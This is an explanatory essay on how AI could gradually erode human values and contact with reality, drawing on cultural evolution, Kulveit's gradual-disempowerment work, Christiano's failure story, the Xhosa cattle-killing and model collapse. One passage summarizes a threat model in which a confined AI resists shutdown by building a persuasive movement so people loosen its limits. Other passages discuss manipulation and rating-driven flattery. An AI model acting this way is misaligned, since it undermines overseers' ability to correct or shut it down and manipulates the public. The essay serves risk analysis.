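# How AI Could Gradually Erode Human Values and Contact with Reality

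## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Several researchers who study AI risk have described a future in which people's beliefs lose touch with the facts and their values wear away, even though no AI system seizes power, and elections and markets continue. This would happen through changes in culture, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines broadly to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of making culture, choosing among its products and passing them on. If AI systems take over much of that work, different ideas will spread, and they may be less true or worse for the people who hold them.

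In this scenario, AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what people read, watch and discuss. They get this role because they cost little, fit their output to each user, and offer more attention and patience than friends and teachers can. An idea's success then depends more on whether AI systems readily reproduce it and whether users like it immediately, and less on whether it is accurate or does anybody good. People still act on their beliefs, but they learn less from the results, because they hear about them through the same AI systems, or because the results come late or affect somebody else. Their values change too, since people learn much of what to want from the culture around them. Eventually people judge these changes by the values they have acquired from them, and they approve. "It will probably feel fine," Jan Kulveit writes in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*,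 the written version of a talk on culture.

All of this could happen without any person or AI system intending it. If a newspaper's editors kept using whatever kind of headline sold best the week before, the headlines would be lurid after some years, though no editor set out to leave readers worse informed. Kulveit and his co-authors make the same point about AI, writing that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking". Each system might be doing just what its user asked. AI systems already write and recommend a good deal of what people read, so the first step has begun, but the later steps are predictions.

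### A cake recipe and some definitions

Kulveit's usual example of how ideas spread is Black Forest cake. The recipe exists in many versions, and some do better than others because they taste better, use local ingredients or are easier to pass on. Now that people share pictures of food on Instagram, versions that photograph well may have an advantage too. No version is a million words long or deadly to the person making it. Hardly anyone thinks of these as limits, because people have had to remember and cook every recipe so far.

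Suppose this changes. A family asks an AI assistant for a cake recipe. The assistant assembles one from web pages that other AI systems wrote, in the style that earlier users most liked reading. The family posts the recipe online, where other assistants find it, so it can spread widely before anyone bakes the cake. This hardly matters for a recipe, because anyone who bakes a bad cake finds out the same day. But the family might have asked how strictly to raise a child, or whether a tariff would make the country richer. An answer to that kind of question can spread in the same way, but its consequences take years to appear and are mixed with the effects of many other things. If the parents later wonder what went wrong, they may well ask the assistant about that too.

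The terms for describing this come from the study of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others developed by adapting models from biology. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, introduce the subject by asking how humans, who are weak, slow and poor climbers, settled everywhere from the Arctic tundra to the Australian desert. The field's answer is that people learn from one another and so accumulate know-how that no individual could work out alone.

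A *cultural variant* is a belief, value, practice or story that one mind or machine can copy from another, and that can change as it is copied. Each version of the cake recipe is one. A *host* is a person, group or AI system that carries a variant and passes it on. A variant's *fitness* is the number of copies it leaves, whether it helps or harms its hosts. A *selection pressure* is anything that consistently makes some kinds of variant spread more than others, such as a common liking for sugar, or a website's rule for which cakes to show first. *Cultural evolution* is the change in a culture that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. *Virulence* is the harm a variant does to its host. A recipe that makes people ill has high virulence, but it can still have high fitness if it photographs beautifully.

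*Contact with reality* is the degree to which people's beliefs are corrected by evidence and by the consequences of acting on them, which is different from whether the beliefs are true. A doctor with a mistaken theory is in good contact with reality if she follows up her patients, and she will probably drop the theory. Someone who holds a true belief only because everyone around him repeats it is in poor contact, since he would have accepted a false one as easily.

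*Value erosion* means the loss of values that people hold and would endorse on reflection, through pressures they did not choose. The definition leaves a hard question open, because people reflect using ideas from their culture. Kulveit and colleagues concede this, noting that the modern Western attachment to individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past societies. They maintain that one can still ask how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

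The word *drift* has two senses. Biologists use it for change that occurs when chance alone decides which variants are copied. Some researchers who study culture use it the same way and have ways to test for it. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes how the archaeologist Fraser Neiman studied the decoration on pottery from southern Illinois made between about 200 BC and AD 600. He compared the variety of designs in his samples with the variety that a formula from genetics predicts when copying involves no preference. A match suggests drift, whereas a mismatch suggests selection.

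In the looser sense, drift is any slow change that nobody steers and that selection no longer corrects, even if it runs steadily in one direction. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word this way in *Our Big Oops*, where it covers both random walks and predictable slides back toward human nature. He thinks cultures have been drifting for more than a century without AI, because hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into something close to a single elite one, and cultures now hardly ever die out. But he judges drift by whether a culture lasts, and the likely results he lists include more leisure and more democracy, which many people would count as gains. The AI scenario also involves drift in the looser sense, but the standard is human welfare. It is a slow change in beliefs or values that nobody steers and that selection for human welfare no longer corrects.

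### How language models learn

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of text from books and the web. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and it has absorbed much of what the training text contained, including its errors and moral attitudes.

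A network in this state does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on human ratings. Raters see several answers to the same request and mark the better ones. From these judgments the developers train a second network, the *preference model*, to predict which answers people will rate highly. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the preference model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. (Developers now also train models on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result, and they let AI systems do part of the rating.)

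A rater can only judge how an answer looks. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay that argues against training AI on human ratings, compares the method to a software executive rewarding staff for reducing the number of error messages. The staff fix some faults but hide others by removing the messages, so the executive's dashboard improves while the customer's experience probably gets worse.

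In cultural evolution terms, training on text makes a language model a host for whatever people and machines have written, and training on ratings adds a selection pressure toward answers that please. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It can search the web, write files or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Agents matter to the scenario because they can exchange ideas with one another without any person reading them.

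### Manipulation, propaganda and changes of mind

A power-seeking AI might also set out to change human values, and the outcome could look much like drift. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI system confined to one data center. The system reasons that any grab for physical power could get it shut down, so it works to make its shutdown unpopular. It builds a movement by offering the devoted quasi-religious imagery, offering people in the middle a story of economic renewal, and telling the elite that resistance is hopeless and joining would benefit them. As values shift, people loosen the limits on what the AI may do. The post describes the idea as very uncertain. The scenario requires one dominant AI and a long period in which AI systems can persuade large numbers of people but cannot yet seize infrastructure.

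The post mentions only in passing that selection pressures on many loosely connected systems might produce a similar result, and sets that version aside. That version corresponds to drift, and it calls for different remedies. Investigators who suspect a plan can look for signs of it in the system's behavior and switch the system off. Drift involves no plan, and switching off one system among thousands would leave the pressures in place. The line between scheming and drift is not perfectly sharp. One reader of the post replied that AI systems trained on human feedback might push opinion in a pro-AI direction without scheming, and that AI companies might do it on purpose.

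That last possibility would be propaganda, which people have long practiced and now produce with AI. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) uses its title as the name for AI propaganda and covers only strategies that shape a group's decisions "intentionally, by design". A propaganda campaign has a sponsor who wants something. It may well speed up drift by filling the channels with unchecked material, but drift would continue after the sponsor stopped paying, and it need not serve anyone's interests.

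If a person talks a question through with an AI system, checks what it tells her and gives up a prejudice, she has lost a value for good reasons, which is not erosion. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers a way to tell such cases from manipulation. He argues for stricter standards for AI-generated content than people ordinarily apply to one another, and he counts a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under better conditions, roughly with the relevant information and time to think. This standard fits the definition of value erosion well, but it applies to statements one at a time. In the drift scenario, every answer might pass the test, and the harm would come from which answers spread.

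### From measurable goals to culture

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published an influential early version of the idea in *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019. He doubted the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity, and he called the first half of his alternative "going out with a whimper".

Christiano's argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because there is no quick way to measure success. Christiano summarizes the contrast as "persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true". Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous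 scale, so it favors persuasion. For now, he writes, people steer the world partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. In his scenario, their reasoning gradually becomes weaker relative to methods honed by trial and error, until it can no longer compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception" that keeps improving.

In his examples, police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and creating a false sense of security. Lawmakers pass laws that appear to help their constituents, but the process comes to damage the public's ability to perceive problems. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have done so. For a while, people notice such failures and patch them. Then the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is itself done by trial and error, aimed at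 another measurable target.

Christiano expects no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for some time, and thoughtful observers cannot tell whether the situation is good or bad. States that put on the brakes fall behind economically and militarily. (The second half of his post concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves and ends in open catastrophe, which makes it a different scenario.)

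In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, suggested that AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest of engineered ideas, could leave all humans "effectively insane". Christiano considered this a separate problem from the one he was describing, which was the failure to solve *intent alignment*, or building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Dai thought it was an extreme case of the same problem. If Christiano is right, people could solve intent alignment and still lose touch with reality, although he added that well-aligned AI might help them deal with the danger.

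Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the slow decline would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo the kind of manipulation already found on click-maximizing social media, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose everything else. Christiano's post describes how things would go if they went wrong. He thought it most likely that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he acknowledged that the period he described might look brief to an onlooker.

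Other writers, including Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, considered how competition could lead to the loss of human values, and Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems themselves. Kulveit and his co-authors made culture central to the argument in January 2025. A version of their paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By *gradual disempowerment* they mean the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in running them. They argue that printing presses and video cameras changed culture greatly, but people were still needed to copy and spread it, whereas AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in every role it plays in culture. That could remove a check on harmful ideas, which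 used to die out along with the communities they ruined.

In the milder outcome they foresee, human culture flourishes as never before but loses its importance. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but live in states that others dominate. They do not call this outcome bad in itself, but they worry that people would have less power to keep harmful ideas in check, which might speed up "maladaptive cultural drift".

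The paper also differs from Christiano on alignment. His story begins with a failure to make AI systems do what people want, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors argue that aligning each individual system would not be enough. Others have taken up this idea. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, which announced a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, asked participants to assume that advanced AI would be controllable or alignable, and to consider, among other things, what would happen if AI systems developed a parallel culture.

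Kulveit's later talk dealt only with culture. He thinks people find a misaligned culture harder to grasp than a misaligned economy or state because their ideas are part of who they are, and they would rather not inspect them closely. He also argues that money and votes do not protect people whose preferences have been hijacked. When a reader complained that writing on the subject stays too abstract, Kulveit listed some forms the process might take. People might come to accept *successionism*, the view that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and should be given the future, and hand over their resources accordingly. They might plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure and stop caring about anything outside. A culture mediated by AI might gradually restrict their freedom in the name of preventing harm. The reader thanked him but did not see a special crisis in the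 list. The reader replied that many people will use their resources badly by their own standards in any future, and that being persuaded to do so by an AI-made culture falls within a wide spectrum of such cases.

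## What has kept human beliefs and values compatible with human survival, and how could AI weaken it?

Culture has often led people to act foolishly, yet humanity has survived. Whether AI would make matters worse depends on what has limited the damage so far. Kulveit and colleagues argue that beliefs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so beliefs that ruin their holders tend to disappear with them, and beliefs that help their holders tend to spread.

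This selection works on both individuals and groups. People rarely adopt a belief unless they get something from it, even if only excitement or the comfort of having a prejudice confirmed. Groups that adopt a ruinous practice lose out to their neighbors, and the practice declines with them. Kulveit and his co-authors think that harmful customs that last usually give their hosts some benefit. People also steer culture on purpose, by teaching children, criticizing one another and deciding what to publish. Selection does not favor happiness directly. Kulveit and his co-authors compare it to the evolution of pain, which spares animals many injuries although natural selection favors only reproduction. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for regulating AI's effects on culture, calls culture's dependence on human hosts "a weak but real guardrail."

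### Why people copy harmful beliefs at all

The argument rests on the work of Boyd and Richerson, whose *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) examined how genes and culture affect each other. Many evolutionary researchers at the time thought culture could not lead people far from behavior that helps them reproduce. *Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers 1988) sets out their reasoning, which Boyd and Richerson had named the argument from natural origins. If learned behavior had tended to leave people with fewer descendants, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture. People still have that capacity, so what they learn should on the whole help them reproduce.

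Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, reply that culture can be beneficial overall and still allow a lot of harm. They use the kayak to explain why. Arctic hunters built kayaks that could cross rough, freezing seas and sustain speeds of up to seven knots, and some weighed less than 15 kilograms. A young Aleut hunter can try one or two changes to his father's design, but he will learn little from so few trials in such variable conditions, and a bad design can drown him. He does better to copy what he sees almost exactly. Over many generations, small improvements add up to boats far better than any one builder could have made alone.

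This only works if learners take most things on trust, and people who do that will pick up bad ideas too. Natural selection could not solve the problem by giving people better judgment, because no brain can hold a test for every possible belief. Boyd and Richerson compare judgment to the sense of taste. Bitterness warns people off many poisons, but some poisons aren't bitter, and acorns are fine once somebody has leached or cooked them. Judgment is weakest where people cannot easily run a trial or see the result. A leaky kayak is obvious at once, while a person may never find out whether witchcraft works, what causes malaria or how many husbands are best. (Tibetan women, they note, often have two or three.)

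Much of the filtering therefore has to happen after people adopt a belief, when it helps or hurts them. The Shakers, an American sect, were celibate, so they could last only by bringing in outsiders, and they brought in too few.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's main example of a belief that destroyed the people who held it is a prophecy from southern Africa, which gave his talk *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* its title. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a teenage girl in what is now the Eastern Cape, reported meeting two men who gave the names of people long dead. They told her that the whole Xhosa nation would rise from the dead if the living slaughtered all their cattle, which they said witchcraft had defiled. People were also to stop planting, and to dig new grain pits and build large enclosures for the cattle to come. Her uncle Mhlakaza promoted the prophecy, the Xhosa king, Sarhili,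 backed it, and the slaughter went on for thirteen months.

Kulveit says the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and about 40,000 people starved. The historian Jeff Peires gives the same figures in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987). He takes the cattle figure from a colonial official's letter and the death figure from a newspaper and a bishop, and both figures agree with his own estimates. The cattle figure is rough because the letter dates from January 1857, four months before the killing ended. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and the same number of deaths. At least another 40,000 people left home to look for food.

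Peires also writes that about 85 percent of Xhosa men killed their cattle. He explains in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986) that he used population returns for seven chiefdoms, counting the men who had gone by December 1857 as believers and most of those who remained as unbelievers. These were the most affected chiefdoms in British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa territory that Britain had annexed, so the share among all Xhosa men may have been lower.

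The prophecy made more sense at the time than it does now. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship from Europe in 1853, had killed about 100,000 Xhosa cattle. Chief Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Many owners were already slaughtering their animals before the disease could kill them. The Xhosa had just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and seized their herds, and missionaries had been telling them for decades that the dead would rise. Peires concludes that the movement's central beliefs were "neither irrational nor atavistic."

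The believers were nevertheless in poor contact with reality. Most of them never visited Nongqawuse and relied on rumor. Some who did visit her were unconvinced. Mjuza, the son of an earlier prophet, had been ready to believe until he met her and decided she was a fake. Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for mid-August 1856. When nothing happened, she and her uncle blamed the people who had not killed their cattle, so the failure became a reason to kill more cattle. The movement survived further disappointments in November, January and February before it collapsed in May 1857. By then, Peires writes, some 80 percent of the Xhosa were dead or wandering in search of food.

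Kulveit concludes that the belief "died with the community that it destroyed," but the community survived. The Xhosa lost almost all their remaining land, though as one reader of the talk pointed out, they now number more than nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. The belief ended because the prophecy failed, not because all the Xhosa died.

Nor did the whole family of ideas disappear. Forty years earlier Mjuza's father, Nxele, had told people to destroy their corn and kill their red cattle, and around 1850 a prophet named Mlanjeni asked for the yellow and dun ones. Nongqawuse's version demanded every animal. The expectation of a redeemer outlived the famine and, according to Peires, remained powerful well into the twentieth century. The later prophecy that he quotes foretells family quarrels followed by lasting peace, and it doesn't mention killing cattle. So less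 virulent versions existed before and after the most virulent one, which burned itself out in about a year. That fits the argument about hosts better than Kulveit's own telling does. (Biologists describe a similar trade-off in germs, between how much harm a strain does and how far it spreads.)

The disaster also favored some values over others, in a way few Xhosa would have chosen. Perhaps 15 percent of the Xhosa refused to kill their cattle. The Xhosa called these people *amagogotya*, "hard" or stingy, and called the believers *amathamba*, "soft," meaning willing to put the community before oneself. Wealthy men led the refusers, and one of the best known sold meat and corn that custom required him to share. In one chiefdom, a considerable number of refusers came out of the famine well-off and bought plows, wagons and oxen. Starvation thus selected against a false belief about cattle, but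 it also favored people who had already abandoned an old duty of mutual aid.

### Selection in numbers

George Price, an American chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published a formula in 1970 that makes the argument precise. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one round of copying to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait of each holder, w is the number of copies the holder leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection. Its covariance, Cov(w,z), is positive if holders with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures change during copying, such as a teacher's correction or a listener's mistake. In that term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a holder and the holder's copies, and E means the average over all holders.

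To use invented numbers, suppose half of a population holds a useful belief and half holds a harmful one. Let z be 0 for the useful belief and 1 for the harmful one, so that z̄ is the harmful belief's share. Each holder of the useful belief passes on 1.1 copies, and each holder of the harmful one passes on 0.9, perhaps because it makes them ill. The average number of copies, w̄, is 1.0. The covariance is the average of w times z (0.45) minus w̄ times z̄ (0.5), or −0.05. If everyone copies faithfully, the second term is zero, and the harmful belief's share falls from 50 percent to 45 percent.

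Suppose AI systems also help spread both beliefs, adding 0.1 copies per holder to the useful one and 0.5 to the harmful one. The totals are then 1.2 and 1.4, and w̄ is 1.3. The covariance is now 0.05, which divided by 1.3 gives about 0.04, so the harmful belief rises to about 54 percent. It still makes its holders ill, and by themselves they still pass on fewer copies than holders of the useful belief do. The table shows this case and two in which AI helps both beliefs equally.

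| Source of copies | Useful belief, copies per holder | Harmful belief, copies per holder | Harmful share after one round | Harmful share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.1 | 0.9 | 45% | 12% |
| AI adds 0.1 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 54% | 82% |
| AI adds 0.5 to each | 1.6 | 1.4 | 47% | 21% |
| AI adds 10 to each | 11.1 | 10.9 | 50% | 45% |

The reader who brought up the size of the Xhosa population also objected that most ideas in the world do not need Xhosa minds to spread, yet nobody expects world culture to evolve against the Xhosa. Another commenter asked why a culture that no longer depended on people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. In the example, equal help from AI never makes the harmful belief grow, but enough of it almost removes the penalty for harming people, so the belief is still at 45 percent when it would otherwise have dwindled to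 12. For harmful beliefs to gain ground, something has to favor them. Kulveit guesses that the winners would be beliefs that persuade people to pour resources into having AI systems spread them.

The second term shows the effect of deliberate steering. In the case where AI adds 0.1 and 0.5, suppose one in ten people who would have picked up the harmful belief learns the useful one instead, thanks to a good teacher or a skeptical friend. The second term is then about −0.05, which outweighs the gain from selection, and the harmful belief falls to just over 48 percent. A fairly modest amount of correction is enough in this case. AI systems could supply some of it, or they could garble useful beliefs as they pass them on, which would push the term the other way.

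Price's formula holds for any population because it follows from the definitions, so it can't be used to find the actual numbers. It also has no term for welfare, so with or without AI, selection would not act against a belief that makes people miserable but doesn't make them pass it on less.

### What AI could change

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over roles in culture that only people used to fill. Sahoo divides these roles into making cultural products, choosing which ones reach an audience, and talking with people as they work out what they think. He considers AI taking over the last role the most profound change, because people form and test their values in conversation with friends, teachers and opponents. In the example, handing over these roles would add copies whose number need not depend on how the human holders are doing.

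People may find it hard to avoid AI systems once much discussion runs through them, because they would miss part of the culture. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that some of that culture could become as difficult to enter without AI as the legal system is without a lawyer. They also expect AI to produce subtler versions of spam, online radicalization and addictive social media. People would encounter these new dangers before learning to recognize them, since it took decades of painful experience for the public to become more aware of the existing ones.

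AI would also change which cultural variants spread. It might favor ones that AI systems easily understand and pass on, or that benefit AI systems. Even a weak preference could be enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups of people invented categories for unfamiliar things. The groups ended up with similar systems, even though their members thought quite differently, because weak biases toward some judgments moved everyone in the same direction. The participants were human, so the experiments cannot show which variants AI systems would favor, but they suggest that a slight, consistent bias in whoever passes ideas on can determine which ones a whole population adopts.

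Speed is a separate danger, and Kulveit and colleagues think it would matter even if human tastes still decided what spread. AI systems could test huge numbers of stories, slogans and moral arguments to find those that best exploit human weaknesses. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests could give way to something more immediately appealing. In the second row of the table, the harmful belief takes ten rounds to reach 82 percent, which is about 250 years if a round is a human generation but less than three months if it is a week. The Xhosa took more than a year to be sure that the dead would not return. Corrections could also spread faster, but only after somebody had noticed the problem, and slow consequences would not appear any sooner.

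Most of this is prediction. Sahoo says social media has already shown the process at work, with recommendation algorithms radicalizing politics and shifting elections, but the only source he cites for this is from 2014.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. The milder, which they call *relative disempowerment*, is the outcome already described, in which human culture thrives but has little influence. AI systems make most entertainment and teaching material, still for human audiences, and also select and interpret it. Human creators keep small niches or direct AI systems, and some start writing mainly for AI readers, much as people now make videos to suit a recommendation algorithm.

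In *absolute disempowerment*, people stop benefiting from culture. It might become too fast and strange for them to follow, or it might turn against them, with networks of AI systems fighting over ideas and using people as a resource. Until now, an ideology hostile to humanity has needed enough living humans to keep it going. With AI hosts, it would no longer need them. Going by the example, AI that copied everything equally could bring about relative disempowerment, but an actively harmful culture would require AI that gave harmful beliefs an advantage, or a long run of bad luck.

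### Did selection ever favor true beliefs?

Beliefs can be compatible with survival without being true. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several colleagues have gone further, arguing that evolution drives accurate perception to extinction. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of salt, dies from too little or too much, and can sense only two conditions. If it senses "more salt" and "less salt," it knows something true about the world but often eats the wrong thing. If it instead senses "good for me" and "bad for me," it eats well but cannot tell a shortage from an excess.

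Hoffman and his colleagues turned this into a theorem called "fitness beats truth." It compares two animals. The first works out the most likely state of the world and acts on that, while the second has perceptions that track only the expected payoff. If each can have n different perceptions, the second strictly outcompetes the first for at least (n − 3)/(n − 1) of all possible ways of assigning payoffs. That is 78 percent for ten perceptions and 98 percent for a hundred.

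Critics answer that most possible ways of assigning payoffs look nothing like a real environment, where similar conditions usually have similar effects. They also note that animals have many goals. Salt that is bad for an animal today may be good for it tomorrow, and knowing the actual amount is useful on both days. Marlene Berke and colleagues published evolutionary simulations in 2022 in which a single perceptual system had to serve many changing goals, and selection favored accurate perception. The theorem is also about the senses, so it has little direct bearing on beliefs that people learn from one another.

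Error also has more ordinary causes. Johnson et al. (2013) explain that when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the best strategy can be a bias toward the less harmful one. If treating a snake as a stick is a hundred times as harmful as jumping away from a stick, it is best to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1 percent. Someone who follows this rule will jump away from many sticks without necessarily believing that they are snakes. McKay and Dennett (2010), in *The evolution of misbelief*, insist on this difference between a cautious policy and a false belief. They start by presuming that true beliefs are adaptive, then look for false ones that evolution favored for their own sake. Of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions qualify, such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities.

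The Xhosa response to lungsickness, a cattle disease, shows that people can have a false theory of a disease and still take sensible precautions against infection. Many blamed it on witchcraft, but they also fenced off their herds, burned the surrounding pasture and kept unfamiliar cattle away. Experience with sick animals could teach them to do this without teaching them about bacteria. People seldom suffer for being wrong about other subjects, as with most opinions about tariffs or ancient history, so the need to survive cannot have done much to make those beliefs accurate. People have had to check them deliberately, for example through experiments and open argument. How far AI would cut people off from reality therefore depends a good deal on how it affects that checking.

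### Had wealth and peace already loosened the limit?

In a 2009 essay, Robin Hanson called the present a "dream time" and imagined how our distant descendants will look back on it. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes a passage in which these descendants note that people spent vast sums on medicine that made nobody healthier and education that made nobody more productive. In Hanson's account, behavior that was once adaptive, with "mostly harmless delusions," has become "strange and dreamy." If he is right, people were losing touch with the consequences of their beliefs well before language models existed.

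Hanson's later writing on cultural drift adds a mechanism, which *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* explains step by step from a 2024 talk he gave. Hanson argues that evolution between species produces more adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Because so many cultures have merged, and famine and war have become rarer, almost all change now happens within the remaining cultures. Much of this change comes from activists, whom *Our Big Oops* describes as modern society's greatest heroes, and has little to do with whether the culture will last. Differences in birth rates still favor some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect.

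If Hanson is right, AI would remove a protection that has mostly gone already, which weakens the contrast Kulveit and his co-authors draw between a human past and an AI future. But his argument is about whole cultures dying out, and individuals in rich and peaceful countries still learn from their own mistakes. Parents whose child reacts badly to a home remedy, for example, will probably stop using it. If they ask an AI assistant what went wrong and its answer points to something else, they may keep using the remedy. AI could thus damage a kind of correction that wealth and peace have not removed.

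Researchers also disagree about how well adapted cultures were. In *Human cultures are primarily adaptive at the group level*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson reports that four working groups at a conference reached the consensus stated in his title. He admits that this may sound suspect coming from a lifelong proponent of group selection, and he leaves the participants free to dispute it. If he is right, competition between groups did much to keep human beliefs and values compatible with survival, as Kulveit and Hanson claim.

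Competition between groups kept values compatible with survival, but it caused terrible suffering, since groups mostly lost by starving, being conquered or breaking up. Hanson doesn't want to rely on that again. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation."

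## What happens when people and AI systems learn from each other's output?

In May 2024, Google's AI began suggesting glue to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, an idea it got from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. A journalist then made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit uses the story as a small, harmless example of a loop in which an AI system's output prompts a person to write something, other AI systems take in the writing, and it shapes their output.

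The writing can get back into AI systems by two routes. Developers may add it to the text they use to train their next model, which takes months. Personas, the characters that models take on in conversation, can spread this way too. An AI system that searches the web can find the article the same day. Kulveit says the article got into training data, but a system that cites an article has probably just looked it up, so the loop may not have required a new model. The article also didn't have to contain anything false for AI systems to turn the journalist's report of making a strange pizza into a recipe.

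Anyone who makes that recipe will notice the mistake, but *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a case that is harder to catch. Someone writing about the best movie of all time asks ChatGPT for a list, then writes the article herself. If a chatbot later finds the article, the article looks like an independent opinion, even though the list came from a chatbot. Software that detects machine-written text won't flag it, because a person wrote it. According to the paper, writers who all relied on Google's top results already created this kind of repetition, but AI makes it much easier to produce.

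### How machines take part in culture

People have always learned from one another's output, so adding machines to this exchange matters only if they change what gets passed on. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) offer a framework for studying how they might. They define machine culture as culture that machines generate or pass on, and examine how machines affect variation, transmission and selection, the three processes that make culture evolve.

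Machines can add variation, as they did in the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it made a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. A later program's ratings suggest that professional play had hardly improved since 1950 but improved sharply after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's ideas and also began making moves that neither people nor the program had made before. Unlike most of culture, Go has rules that settle who won, so AlphaGo could play against itself and keep what worked.

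Machines can also alter what they pass on. Psychologists study such changes with retelling chains, in which each person retells the previous person's version of a story. Brinkmann and his colleagues report that threatening and disgusting details are more likely to be passed on in these chains, and that language models acquire a bias toward negative and threatening information from human text. Such biases tend to grow with repetition, so a story that passes through many models could end up more alarming than the original, even if each model summarized it fairly well. Chains that include both people and machines may behave differently, because machines might preserve things that people would forget.

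Ranking algorithms choose which posts people see, and people choose among AI systems by rating their answers or switching to another chatbot. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that the models people favor go on to influence people, so neither side selects the other by a fixed standard. Researchers also use language models to measure a culture and forecast where it is going. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that these forecasts get worse as the measurements get better, because the models are now part of the culture they are used to measure.

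Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people retain what they learn from a machine. In 2022, people copied an AI system's unintuitive but better solutions, though later learners did not adopt them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues found a more lasting effect in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025). They set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines that had found a strategy people seldom discover but can easily learn. Most of these populations kept the strategy for several generations, according to the German science news service idw. Because the strategy was also the best one available, the experiment does not show whether a harmful idea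 from a machine would last as long.

### What a chain of models forgets

Training models on other models' output can degrade them, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) demonstrates this with a program simple enough to inspect completely. The program learned which words tend to follow which in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. It then generated 30,000 words, a new copy learned from those, and so on for twelve generations. The first generation's sentences were odd but readable. The last generation produced "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." By then, about 80 percent of the rarer words had disappeared.

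The rarer words vanished by chance. A word that occurs once in 30,000 may not turn up in the next 30,000, and after that it can't come back. Biologists call this drift, and Le predicted the losses to within three percentage points using the branch of genetics that Neiman applied to pottery from Illinois. About half of the rarer words survived when a tenth of each generation's text came from the real book, and 86 percent survived when half of it did. Keeping all the earlier text and adding to it prevented the loss entirely, so a developer with a good archive can avoid this kind of collapse.

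Developers usually filter machine-written text before training on it, but a filter that favors the most probable text makes the loss of rarer words worse. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from 2022, and discarded half of each generation's output. When Le discarded text at random, 57 percent of the rarer words remained after ten generations. When Le kept the half that the model rated most probable, 5 percent remained.

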